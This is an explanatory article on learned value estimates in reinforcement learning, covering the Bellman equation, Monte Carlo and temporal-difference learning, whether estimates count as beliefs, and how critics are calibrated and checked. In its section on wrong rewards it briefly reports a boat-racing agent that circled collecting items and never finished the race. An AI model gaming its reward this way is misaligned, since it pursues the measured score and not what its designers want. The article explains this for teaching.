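# How far an agent can rely on its learned value estimates

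## What is a learned value estimate?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns what to do by acting and collecting rewards. The agent might play chess, steer a robot or answer questions. Many agents rely on a learned value estimate, which is a numerical prediction of how much reward will follow from the current situation, or from a particular action in it. In chess, the estimate might be the chance of winning from the current position.

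The standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) describes a method for efficiently estimating values as the most important component of almost every algorithm it considers. Agents choose actions based on values, but the environment directly provides, more or less, only rewards. An agent has to estimate values from experience and re-estimate them as it gains more.

### Rewards, returns and values

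A *state* is the situation the agent is in, an *action* is one of the choices open to it there, and a *reward* is a number it receives after acting. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks actions. The rule may involve chance: "go left seven times in ten" is a policy. The *return* is the total reward from some point on, with later rewards usually discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and the discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step later counts for nine tenths as much, and a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end. If every episode ends, as in a game, designers can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

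The return from a state can vary if the environment or the policy involves chance, so the theory uses the average, or expected, return. The *true value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from s if the agent follows a given policy from then on. The true value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the policy afterwards. A *value estimate* is a learned prediction of either quantity, and the *critic* is the part of the agent, usually a neural network, that produces it.

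*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value as the first of its practical pitfalls. In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. The discount factor is 0.9. One special square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because the agent then lands in a spot from which it will probably hit the edge. Another gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because the agent lands within reach of more reward.

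The values of neighbouring states constrain one another. If a step from s yields reward r and leads to s′, the return from s is r plus γ times the return from s′. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = E( r + γV(s′) )

In words, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the state that comes next. The E stands for an average over the actions the policy might pick and over what the environment might then do. With π(a|s) for the probability that the policy picks a, and p(s′, r|s, a) for the probability of what follows, the full form is

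V(s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′, r|s, a) (r + γV(s′)),

where the sum runs over every action, next state and reward. For a given policy, only one set of values satisfies this equation at all states at once.

### A two-state example

Suppose state A always leads to state B and pays nothing on the way. From B the episode ends, with a payment of 1 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise. With a discount of 0.9,

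V(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × V(B) = 0.54

A run that starts from A returns either 0.9 or 0, never 0.54. The value, 0.54, is the average return an agent would get over a great many runs.

The number is also correct only for one policy, one reward and one discount. In the next example, B offers a choice between the same gamble and a sure payment of 0.2, so Q(B, gamble) = 0.6 and Q(B, sure) = 0.2. The table starts with the original case and then changes one thing at a time.

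| Case | V(B) | V(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gamble, prize of 1, discount 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Policy: always take the sure payment | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Policy: toss a fair coin between the two | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Reward: the prize is 2 | 1.20 | 1.08 |
| Reward: moving from A to B costs 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Discount: 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

An estimate of 0.54 for A is correct only in the top row. This matters because most agents change their policy as they learn, which changes the true values.

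### Learning the numbers

Anyone who knows all the probabilities can solve the Bellman equation directly, as above. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) distinguishes dynamic programming, the classical method, which needs the rewards and transition probabilities, from reinforcement learning, which works from sampled transitions. Each sampled transition records a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

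The simplest method is to average returns. A *Monte Carlo* learner waits until an episode ends, records the return that followed each state it visited, and averages each state's returns over many episodes. If it counts only the first visit to a state in each episode, the mean is correct on average, and its typical error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of returns. In the example, single returns from B scatter around 0.6 with a standard deviation of about 0.49, so the mean is typically off by about 0.05 after 100 visits and 0.005 after 10,000.

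A *temporal-difference* (TD) learner does not wait for the end. After every step it adjusts its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α( r + γV(s′) − V(s) )

The step size α is a small fraction, so each update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the target r + γV(s′). Because that target contains another estimate, the method is called *bootstrapping*, or learning "a guess from a guess", as Sutton and Barto put it. They compare it with Monte Carlo learning using the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip. Twenty-five minutes later, the driver is stuck on the highway and expects to need another 25. A Monte Carlo learner can't correct the 30-minute estimate until the driver gets home, whereas a TD learner can shift it towards 50 immediately.

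Bootstrapping can pass errors from one estimate to another. If the estimate for B is 0.8 when it should be 0.6, every trip from A to B pushes the estimate for A towards 0.72. More trips from A to B will not fix this error until rewards at B have corrected the estimate there.

Monte Carlo and TD learning can give different estimates from the same data. Sutton and Barto imagine eight episodes with no discounting. One starts in A, moves to B with no reward, and ends with no reward. The other seven start in B, and six of them end with a reward of 1. Both methods estimate V(B) as 3/4. Monte Carlo estimates V(A) as 0, because the only episode that included A had a return of 0. TD learning, applied repeatedly to the same episodes, settles on 3/4 for V(A), because the one visit to A led to B with no reward. The Monte Carlo estimate for A matches the observed return exactly, but the TD estimate should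 predict future returns better if what happens after B does not depend on how the agent got there. This condition, the Markov property, is an assumption about the states, and it may not hold if the agent has a poor description of its situation.

Both methods reach the true values if they have enough data, a fixed policy and a table with one entry per state. In 2018 Sutton and Barto knew of no proof that either method gets there faster, though TD learners had usually been faster in practice.

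*Q-learning*, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, applies bootstrapping to the choice of actions. The agent moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward plus the highest value estimate among the next actions, discounted by γ. It therefore estimates the value of always choosing the best action, whatever it does while learning. This is called *off-policy* learning because the agent follows one policy while learning about another. Taking the largest of several noisy estimates tends to push the target too high, an error called maximization bias.

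In Sutton and Barto's cliff experiment, an agent crosses a grid where the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and −100 for a fall, and it picks a random action one time in ten. The agent using Q-learning learned the values of the path along the edge, but kept falling off because of its random moves. An agent using Sarsa, a variant whose target uses the action the agent actually takes next, learned a longer path away from the cliff and collected more reward during training. The Q-learning values were correct for an agent that never acts randomly, but this agent sometimes did.

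### How an estimate enters a decision

The simplest way to use value estimates is to pick the option with the highest one. Sutton and Barto's introductory example is a tic-tac-toe player that keeps a table of estimated winning chances, one for each position. Every unfinished position starts at 0.5. On most turns, the player makes the move that leads to the highest entry. Occasionally it moves at random to see positions it would otherwise never reach. Only the order of the estimates matters here, so adding 0.1 to every entry would not change any moves.

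An estimate can also serve as a baseline. Some agents store their policy separately from their values, and training makes an action more or less probable according to its *advantage*, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much the action's value exceeds the policy's average. In state B under the coin-toss policy, the gamble's advantage is +0.2 and the sure payment's is −0.2, so training makes the gamble more probable.

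Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots, in this way. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the terms apply. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the policy is the model itself. The reward typically comes only at the end, and the discount is nearly always 1. If the critic predicts 0.6 halfway through an answer that ends up scoring 1, the difference of +0.4 makes the tokens after that point more probable. A final score of 0 would give −0.6 and make them less probable. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise in training without changing its average direction.

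Search programs also use value estimates. A program can rarely follow every line of play to its end, so it can stop after a few moves, estimate the value of the position it has reached, and search further along the lines that look best. Yang and colleagues report that researchers have applied tree search in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, to partial chains of reasoning in language models. They also describe a lighter kind of guidance, in which a separate value network adds its Q-values to the language model's scores for each candidate token without changing the model itself.

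Finally, an estimate can trigger a decision by crossing a threshold. A chess program might resign once its estimated chance of winning drops below 5 percent, or a robot might call for help when its predicted return falls below a set level. These decisions depend on the absolute level of the estimate, so adding 0.1 to every estimate, which was harmless to the tic-tac-toe player, would keep the chess program from ever resigning.

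### Value functions and reward models

Language-model training often involves two learned scorers that are easy to confuse, a *reward model* and a *critic*, or value function. In the usual recipe for training on human preferences, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and developers train the reward model to give the preferred answer the higher score. That score stands in for the reward itself, while the critic predicts how much of the reward is still to come. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) says that the reward model evaluates complete responses and the critic estimates future value from partial ones. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that the two are usually trained differently, since a value function usually learns from answers that the current policy writes, so its targets change whenever the policy does.

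Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured how much reward models and value functions differ in practice. Nikulkov scored only the first halves of paired answers and checked how often the better answer scored higher. An ordinary reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, got this right 51.1 percent of the time, about as often as a coin toss, although it was right on 92.6 percent of complete pairs. Nikulkov then added two terms to the training objective. One pulls the score at every token towards the final score, as in Monte Carlo learning, and the other pulls it towards the score at the next token, as in TD learning. Accuracy on half-answers rose to 84.7 percent, with almost no change on complete ones. An off-the-shelf reward model therefore can't be relied on to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out, but extra training can enable one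 model to both predict this and judge complete answers.

### Wrong predictions and wrong rewards

When an agent acts on a high value estimate and the outcome is bad, the return may have been lower than predicted, which is misprediction, or it may have been as high as predicted but not have measured what people want. Yang and colleagues cite an example of the second problem from a boat-racing game in which the agent earned reward for picking up items as well as for winning. It circled in a small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and never finished the race. A critic could have perfectly predicted the return from circling. Sutton and Barto similarly warn designers of chess agents that an agent rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them even if it loses the game.

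More ordinary experience can reduce an agent's prediction errors, but it does not correct a wrong reward. It may even make things worse, since an agent with accurate predictions is better at pursuing the wrong total reward. When the reward comes from a reward model, a single value estimate can contain both errors, because the critic may mispredict a score that is itself a poor measure of the answer's quality.

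Statisticians divide misprediction into bias and variance. If we train the same agent many times, with new randomness each time, and record its final estimate for state B, the *bias* is the gap between the average estimate and the true value of 0.6. The *variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around their average. An agent that ends up at 0.5 in half the runs and 0.7 in the other half has variance but no bias, while one that always ends up at 0.8 has bias but no variance. Calibration is a different property, the agreement between a prediction and the average return observed across all cases with that prediction.

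All of this is separate from the randomness of the reward at B. An agent that knows the probability is exactly 0.6 still cannot tell whether the next visit will give a reward, and no amount of data would change that. *Epistemic uncertainty*, by contrast, comes from a lack of data or knowledge. Suppose one agent has seen B give a reward on 6 of 10 visits, and another on 6,000 of 10,000. Both estimate the probability at 0.6 and face the same gamble on the next visit, but the typical error of such an estimate is about 0.15 after 10 visits and about 0.005 after 10,000. The size of the error cannot be determined from the estimate alone.

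## Is a value estimate a belief, and what is it a belief about?

An estimate can only be wrong if there is something it should have matched. In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) described a robot system that learns many predictions at once. They treat a value function as a question about future reward and a learned estimate as an answer, which is accurate to the extent that it matches the true value.

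### What would make an estimate true

Once we fix the policy, the reward and the discount, the average return from state A in the earlier example is a definite number, 0.54, so an estimate of it is right or wrong whether or not anyone can check. Sutton and colleagues accept that researchers can rarely measure the error exactly, but the true value still determines how good the estimate is.

Value estimates therefore have what philosophers call truth conditions, the circumstances in which they would be true. They can be more or less accurate, like a belief that a room is about four metres wide.

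Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, separate question parameters, which determine what a prediction is about, from answer parameters, which determine how the agent learns it. The policy, reward and discount are question parameters, while the step size is an answer parameter. If two agents differ only in step size, and one estimates V(A) at 0.54 and the other at 0.60, at least one of them is wrong. If they differ in their discount, estimates of 0.54 and 0.30 can both be right. A different reward can change the subject of the prediction entirely. For example, with a reward of 1 for every move and no discounting, a value estimate is a prediction of how many more moves a game will last.

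It is less clear whether the agent's description of its situation is part of the question or part of the answer. Suppose state B is really two situations that the agent cannot tell apart. In one the gamble pays off nine times in ten, and in the other three times in ten. If the agent meets both equally often, its estimate settles at 0.6, which is correct as an average over the two but wrong for each. If it starts to meet the better one four times in five, the correct average rises to 0.78, although neither situation has changed. Sutton and colleagues treat the description as part of the answer, so for them a coarse description gives a worse answer to the same question. One could also treat it as part of the question, which makes 0.6 the right answer to a vaguer question. Either convention works, but the estimate has no definite truth condition until someone picks one.

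Errors may be small in some states and large in others, so judging a whole set of estimates also requires choosing which states to count. Kearney and Pilarski argue that nothing in the world privileges one set of states over another. They also compared two learned predictions of a robotic arm's elbow angle roughly 2.5 seconds ahead. One rose and fell before the arm moved, but the other, which just tracked the current angle, had the lower error. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020) found something similar in *What's a good prediction?*, where an agent in the game Minecraft learned to predict whether it could touch a wall. The predictor that scored better on a running measure of error indicated a wall only when the agent was already touching one, which its touch sensor had already registered. Low measured error is evidence of accuracy, but it does not show that a prediction is useful for making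 decisions.

Kearney and Oxton (2019) argue in *Making Meaning* that predictions of this kind lack generality and so have no meaning independent of any other process. This seems to me a reason to be careful with the word "belief", but not to deny that the predictions have truth conditions.

A value estimate is a belief in a thin sense, because it can be right or wrong about the world and it guides what the agent does. The agent doesn't need a concept of value for its estimate to be wrong, just as a thermometer can give the wrong temperature without having a concept of heat.

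### How it differs from an ordinary belief

A belief that it will rain makes people take an umbrella only if they dislike getting wet. Many theories of choice therefore separate beliefs about how the world works from desires about how it should be. A value estimate combines the two because it already includes reward, so an agent that always takes the option with the highest estimate needs no further desire to make its choice.

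A value estimate affects what an agent does because the agent's decision rule uses it. An estimate of how many moves remain in a game has the same mathematical form, but it has no effect on play unless the decision rule uses it too. *Reward Function Design* points out that an agent that plans ahead typically ranks its plans with the learned critic and not with the reward itself. The two diverge in unfamiliar situations, and the agent finds out what the reward is only after it has acted.

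Agents that store their policy separately may never consult a value when choosing an action. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that even these agents need values in order to learn, since something has to measure how successful an action was. The basic versions of these agents use such a value for an update and then discard it. The value still shapes behaviour, but is hard to call a standing belief.

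The other difference is that using a value estimate can change what it predicts, whereas a weather forecast does not alter the weather. Suppose the coin-tossing agent correctly estimates the value of state B as 0.4, then compares its two options there and switches to always gambling. The true value of B rises to 0.6, so the old estimate is now wrong. Human beliefs sometimes change what they predict too, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes it fail, but for a learning agent this is routine. The agent's choices also determine what evidence it collects, which is how some wrong estimates persist.

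### When a score feels like a property of the thing

Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, proposes in *Valence & Normativity* that human brains assign thoughts a score of this general kind, which he calls *valence*. If the thought "I'm going to get up" has positive valence, it stays in mind and the person probably gets up. If the valence is negative, the brain replaces the thought, probably with one that involves staying in bed. The person can picture both futures equally well, so the score serves a different purpose from the prediction of what would happen.

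People usually experience valence as an attribute of the thing they are thinking about, rather than as a score. Byrnes calls this a perceptual illusion. In his example, someone who likes the moon gets an impression of coolness every time they see or imagine it, so the moon itself seems cool. On his account, their brain has only learned to raise the score of any thought that involves the moon. He borrows a comparison from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which goodness seems to be attached to things like an XML tag, a label in a computer file.

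In a passage he rewrote in June 2026, Byrnes distinguishes a "valence guess" from actual valence. The guess is a learned estimate of upcoming actual valence, so it is closer than actual valence to a critic's output. The brain often adopts the guess as the actual valence, but sometimes an innate drive overrides it. Byrnes thinks the guess is roughly a weighted sum over the parts of a thought, which would make "my enemy is losing" unpleasant because "my enemy" lowers the sum. He suggests that people enjoy the thought anyway because an innate social drive overrides the guess. If this is right, when no drive overrides the guess, the feeling that something is good cannot confirm the guess, because the guess produced the feeling.

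Much of this is conjecture about the brain. Byrnes presents it as his proposed model and says he is not sure of all the details. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, he writes that nobody yet knows in full detail how the brain's reinforcement learning works. He also names opponents of his view that the cortex learns from scratch, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker. Fox and Loewenstein report that even the more basic idea that brains explicitly represent the values of actions is disputed. The main point holds for artificial agents without any neuroscience, since a tic-tac-toe program's score for a position is an entry in its table, not a property of the board.

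### Is reward evidence about values?

So far the reward has been fixed, and the estimate has been a prediction of it. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, suggest that human reward signals are themselves evidence about the person's own values. They note that someone who says "I thought I wanted X" is describing a mistaken belief about their values. Facts about the outside world do not settle what anyone should want, so the evidence for correcting that belief needs another source, which they propose is reward.

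They illustrate this with escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. A diner enjoys it and concludes that it is good. Then somebody explains what it is, and the diner feels disgusted and thinks less of it. The diner next learns that the dish is healthy and thinks better of it again, by ordinary inference with no new reward signal. Finally, the diner partly discounts the disgust, on the grounds that people have a built-in aversion to eating insects and would feel disgusted whatever their values were.

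Statisticians call this last step *explaining away*. Suppose the diner starts with a 30 percent chance that eating larvae really conflicts with their values, and an independent 50 percent chance that they have the built-in aversion. Either one would certainly cause disgust, and nothing else would. Feeling disgust raises the first probability to 0.3/0.65, or about 46 percent. Learning that they have the aversion brings it back to 30 percent.

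De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, develops a similar view and compares reward with vision. A signal from the retina updates the brain's representation of depth, but that representation is about distance, not the signal. Likewise, reward signals would update estimates of an underlying quantity that de Font-Reaulx calls basic value. Given a table of states, temporal-difference learning can still find the right estimates if the reward signal at each step equals the basic value on average. It fails if the signal is systematically misleading, for example if it tracks sugar when the basic value is healthy eating. An agent could then predict its reward signals perfectly and still be wrong about what it is trying to estimate.

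One objection is that a disappointing experience teaches us about the thing, not about our values. Someone who orders a famous dish and finds it bland has learned that the dish is bland, but they still want tasty food, as they did before. If they come to like bland food ten years later, it seems more natural to say that their values changed than that they discovered what they had valued all along.

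The objection works for the bland dish, since a good enough description of it would have prevented the surprise. It works less well for an example in Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, in which someone thinks they value power enough to step on others to get it, but is far more squeamish than they expected when the moment comes. They may have known everything relevant about the opportunity and still have been wrong about themselves. But this doesn't show that they were wrong about a stable thing called their values. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* accepts this, and says that values are "a thing" only to the extent that one consistent valuation compactly accounts for a person's reward signals. Whether one does is an empirical question.

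It can also be hard to tell which reward signals to trust. Wentworth and Lorell would discount the rush from a drug as interference with the reward signal. A reader commented on the essay that some people instead conclude that they like the drug and that it is awesome. If people discount only the rewards they already disapprove of, reward is weaker evidence about values than their proposal requires. Ordinary reinforcement learning agents do not face this problem, because their designers define true value in terms of reward, so a disappointing return is evidence only about returns.

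### Values in the way possibilities are divided

An agent has to divide the possibilities into options before it can estimate the value of each one. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that some of a person's values lie in how they make this division. Her example is Masha, who grew up keeping Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters to separate meat from dairy, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?" Had she asked whether to eat something spicy, she might have chosen a different meal. Even if her value estimates for meat and dairy were perfectly accurate, she might never consider a curry.

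In reinforcement learning terms, Masha has kept an old *state space*, the set of situations and options that an agent distinguishes. Aronowitz points out that the choice of state space determines which problem the agent is solving. For example, two friends playing tic-tac-toe estimate the values of different things if one tracks only the board and the overall score while the other, a beginner, also watches for winces.

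Aronowitz grants that for some artificial agents, the divisions merely reflect values located elsewhere. A designer can fix the reward first and then pick the most useful description, scoring each one by the expected return of the best plan made with it, minus a penalty for the computation it requires. A robot that trims a hedge maze will then represent the height of the hedges, while one that walks through the maze needs only a floor plan. But people's divisions also come from language, custom and their own past. In one experiment that Aronowitz cites, French speakers watching videos tended to mark a new event when somebody changed direction, and German speakers did not, in line with how the two languages use verbs of motion.

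This evidence supports the claim that divisions have sources other than current rewards. It is weaker evidence that an outdated division is itself a value and not just a habit, and Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether people's former values persist in this way. Influence may also run in the other direction. In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes suggests that valence helps to shape categories, so someone who likes religion but dislikes Scientology is likely to say that Scientology isn't really a religion.

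### What it means to treat an estimate as a fact

People sometimes warn against treating an estimate as a fact. The warning covers at least five separate mistakes:

1. Forgetting the policy and reward that the estimate assumes. An agent learns a value of 0.54 for A while always gambling, and keeps that number after it switches to the sure payment, when the true value is 0.18.
2. Dropping the uncertainty. An agent trusts an estimate of 0.6 from 10 visits as much as one from 10,000.
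3. Counting the estimate as evidence for itself. An agent takes its 0.72 for A as confirmation of its 0.8 for B, although it calculated the first number from the second.
4. Ceasing to test it. A diner has one bad meal at a restaurant and never goes back, even after the chef leaves.
5. Reading predicted reward as goodness. An engineer sees the high value for circling in the boat-racing game and concludes that circling is a good way to race.

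An agent can make any one of these mistakes without the others. A statistician might report the exact uncertainty of the boat's predicted score and still forget that the score was a poor measure of racing. The illusion in the moon example makes the first and last mistakes especially likely. If goodness seems to belong to the thing itself, the agent has no obvious reason to ask which policy or reward it depends on.

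Byrnes also suggests why people stop testing. A designer who tries to imagine how a new widget might fail has to keep an unpleasant outcome in mind, so the exercise itself feels unpleasant and is easy to abandon. He notes that few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, because they soon get wet if they are wrong. By his account, people should deceive themselves more where their errors don't soon hurt them, as in politics.

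### Doesn't an agent have to act on some number?

An agent has to choose somehow, and refusing to act is also a choice. The warning about the five mistakes still applies, because they concern what the agent assumes about its value estimate and what it does with the estimate before and after the choice. None of them consists in acting on the estimate.

Suppose two agents in state B both estimate the gamble at 0.6 and the sure payment at 0.2. Both gamble, and an observer sees no difference. Then both learn that the prize has fallen to a quarter of its old size. One remembers that its estimate assumed the old prize, lowers the estimate to 0.15 and takes the sure payment. The other still estimates the gamble at 0.6 and keeps gambling. Only the second agent treated the estimate as a fact, although both acted on the same number at first.

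The objection is stronger against the second item on the list. Suppose an agent makes a single choice, cares only about the expected return, and will never use what it learns from the outcome. If its estimates are right on average given everything it knows, it loses nothing by ignoring how uncertain they are. But most agents choose repeatedly, and a poorly tested option may be worth trying just for the information. An agent that doesn't keep track of how uncertain its estimates are can't tell which options are worth trying for that reason.

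## How can one check whether a value estimate is right?

One outcome can't show whether an estimate was right. If a critic estimates a state's value at 0.8 and the agent then fails, the estimate may still be correct, because an agent fails one time in five from a state with a true value of 0.8. A check needs many outcomes, either from many states with the same estimate or from repeated runs starting in one state.

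### Calibration

Suppose the return is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, with no discounting. An agent predicts 0.8 in 100 different states, acts once from each, and succeeds in 60. If all the estimates were correct, it would succeed about 80 times, with a standard deviation of 4, so bad luck is very unlikely to explain the shortfall. The estimates for these states are about 0.2 too high on average.

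A critic is *calibrated* if this gap is zero for every estimate it gives. With V̂(s) for the estimate and G for the return, the condition is

E( G | V̂(s) = v ) = v

A critic is calibrated if, for every value v, the average return from the states it estimates at v is v. This average depends on which states the agent visits, so a critic can be calibrated on easy problems and badly calibrated on hard ones.

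Calibration does not guarantee that any single estimate is right. In the example, the true value might be 0.6 in all 100 states, or 60 of them might have a true value of 1 and the other 40 a true value of 0. Changing every estimate to 0.6 would calibrate the agent in both cases, but every estimate would still be wrong in the second.

A critic's estimates are rarely identical, so researchers group similar ones into bins. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) describe two common measures in *Know What You Don't Know*. The *expected calibration error* is the average gap between the mean estimate and the mean outcome in each bin, weighted by bin size. In the example, which has one bin, the error is 0.2. The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each estimate and its outcome, here 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28. Changing every estimate to 0.6 would reduce the calibration error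 to 0 but the Brier score only to 0.24, because no single number can match outcomes that vary.

*Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on language models learning when to use tools, reports a calibration error of 0.238 for a critic that had no preliminary training and predicted about 0.5 for every question. The error was 0.043 with preliminary training.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A useless critic can easily have a low calibration error. If half the states have a true value of 0.75 and the other half 0.45, a critic that predicts the average, 0.6, for every state has no calibration error, even though its estimates don't distinguish the better states from the worse ones.

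| Critic | Estimate where true value is 0.75 | Estimate where true value is 0.45 | Calibrated? | Average error | Correct ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the average | 0.60 | 0.60 | Yes | 0.15 | No |
| 0.2 too high everywhere | 0.95 | 0.65 | No | 0.20 | Yes |
| Exact | 0.75 | 0.45 | Yes | 0 | Yes |

The critic that always gives the average is calibrated, and its estimates are closer to the truth than those of the critic that is 0.2 too high. But an agent choosing between a good state and a bad one would do no better than chance with the first critic, and would choose the good state every time with the second.

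Researchers often measure ranking by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested successive versions of a critic for a language model that solves maths problems. Between training steps 200 and 300, the critic's AUC rose slightly, from 0.923 to 0.930. Over the same period, the share of its estimates that were below 0 or above 1, and so couldn't be probabilities, rose from 4 to 56 percent. A fixed cutoff of about 0.52 also became a less reliable way to pick out correct answers, even though the ranking had improved: the share of answers above it that were correct fell from 80 to 54 percent.

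A critic can also get a high AUC by telling easy problems from hard ones, even if it can barely predict which attempt at a given problem will succeed. When the critic had seen only the first 256 tokens of each answer, its AUC was 0.958 over all problems but 0.526, close to chance, for attempts at the same problem. At 4,096 tokens, the AUC for attempts at the same problem was 0.836. The overall AUC is therefore a poor guide to how well an agent can use the critic to choose among attempts at one problem.

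### What each use of an estimate needs

An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate, like the tic-tac-toe player, only needs to rank the options correctly. But an error shared by all its estimates can do harm if the agent compares one of them with a number without that error. For example, suppose a gamble is worth 0.6, the agent estimates it at 0.8, and the alternative is a sure payment of 0.7. The agent takes the gamble and, on average, gets 0.1 less than the sure payment.

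When a value estimate serves as a baseline in training, an error in it leaves the average policy update unchanged if the error depends only on the state and not on the action. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes the standard proof. Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.8 and the true value is 0.6. A success then gets an advantage of +0.2 instead of +0.4, and a failure gets −0.8 instead of −0.6. The average advantage of every action falls by 0.2. These shifts cancel out in the average update because the action probabilities must add up to 1, so training can't make every action less probable at once.

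The effects of an error in the value estimate cancel only on average. A single batch of training data contains a limited number of actions, so the error adds noise. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, also breaks the exact cancellation because it reuses each batch for several updates and limits how far they can change the policy. *Start Classifying* (2026) found that a standard critic overestimated the chances of success for partial answers that were likely to fail. When one of these answers succeeds anyway, its advantage is too small, so training reinforces the rare success less than it should.

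Thresholds and budgets need calibration. Park and colleagues studied process reward models, which score partial solutions, and read each score as the probability that the solution will end correctly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, a success rate of 0.8 requires 3 attempts and a rate of 0.2 requires 21. If the estimate is 0.8 but the true rate is 0.2, the program stops after 3 attempts, and the probability of at least one success is only 49 percent.

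Park and colleagues saw this in their experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. It solved 23 percent of a set of maths problems in one attempt, and 48 percent when a reward model chose the best of 64 attempts. Budgets based on the raw scores allowed about one attempt per problem, so accuracy stayed at 23 percent. Budgets based on recalibrated scores allowed 41 attempts on average, and accuracy reached 46 percent. Part of this gain may come from caution rather than calibration, since they set these budgets from the low end of the recalibrated range. They still used the original scores to pick the best answer, because only the budget needed recalibration.

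### Restarting from the same state

If the agent can return to a state, the most direct check is to restart from it many times, follow the policy to the end each time, and average the returns. For a success rate p, the standard error of the average over n runs is

√( p(1 − p) / n ).

The standard error of the average return over n runs is the standard deviation of a single return divided by √n. If the true success rate is 0.6, measuring it to within 0.04 with 95 percent confidence takes about 580 runs. Halving the margin to 0.02 takes four times as many.

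Li, Yan and colleagues used this check to test whether a critic's estimates followed an answer's changing chance of success as a language model wrote it, and found that they often did not. They stopped each of 64 answers at 19 points and had the model write at least 128 continuations from each point. If the 95 percent margin of error was still above 0.04, they added more, up to a total of 256. Checking these 1,216 estimates took between 156,000 and 311,000 continuations of up to 8,192 tokens each. Even with 256 continuations per point, the margin would have been about 0.06 where the success rate was near one half.

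Checking calibration takes far fewer runs than checking individual estimates, because it needs only one outcome from each of many states. The 100 runs in the first example were enough to reveal an average error of 0.2, but finding out which states had the wrong estimates would require restarting from each state repeatedly.

Repeated runs used to check a value estimate must use the policy and reward that the estimate is about. Even changing how randomly a language model picks its words changes the policy. The runs can show that the estimate mispredicts the reward, but not that the reward itself is wrong.

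Restarting is easy with a saved game or a half-written answer, but a doctor can't return a patient to the start of an illness and try another treatment. In such cases, researchers have to use records gathered under other policies. This is called off-policy evaluation, and it has its own problems.

### Why a small Bellman error is weak evidence

A less demanding test requires no restarts. True values satisfy the Bellman equation, so one can compare each estimate with its bootstrapped target, r + γV̂(s′). The difference between the estimate and the average target is the *Bellman error*. If the discount is below 1 and this error is zero in every state the policy can reach, the estimates for those states are all correct.

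It is tempting to conclude that a small Bellman error means nearly correct estimates. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show that this is wrong, partly because errors can cancel. If Δ(s) is the error of the estimate at s, then

Bellman error at s = Δ(s) − γ E( Δ(s′) ).

Suppose the discount is 0.99 and every estimate is 100 too high. The Bellman error is 100 − 99 = 1. If each estimate is instead either 1 too high or 1 too low, at random, the average Bellman error is still about 1, although the estimates are a hundred times more accurate. At this discount, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

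Missing data cause a separate problem, because wrong estimates can have a measured Bellman error of zero if they are consistent with each other. In the earlier two-state example, with a discount of 0.9, the true values of A and B are 0.54 and 0.6. If the data include steps from A to B but nothing about what happens at B, estimates of 0.72 and 0.8 have a measured error of zero, because 0.72 = 0.9 × 0.8. Estimates of 9 and 10 also have a measured error of zero.

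Fujimoto and colleagues found both problems in practice. They trained critics to evaluate fixed policies for five simulated robots, where they could measure true values by running the policies. One method minimized the Bellman error directly. Another, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trained the estimates towards fixed targets and then updated the targets. On a simulated humanoid, with data from a policy that acted at random half the time, direct minimization reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, against 484 for fitted Q-evaluation. But the estimates from direct minimization were off by 63 percent of the average true value, compared with 10 percent for fitted Q-evaluation, so choosing the critic with the lower Bellman error would have given much less accurate values.

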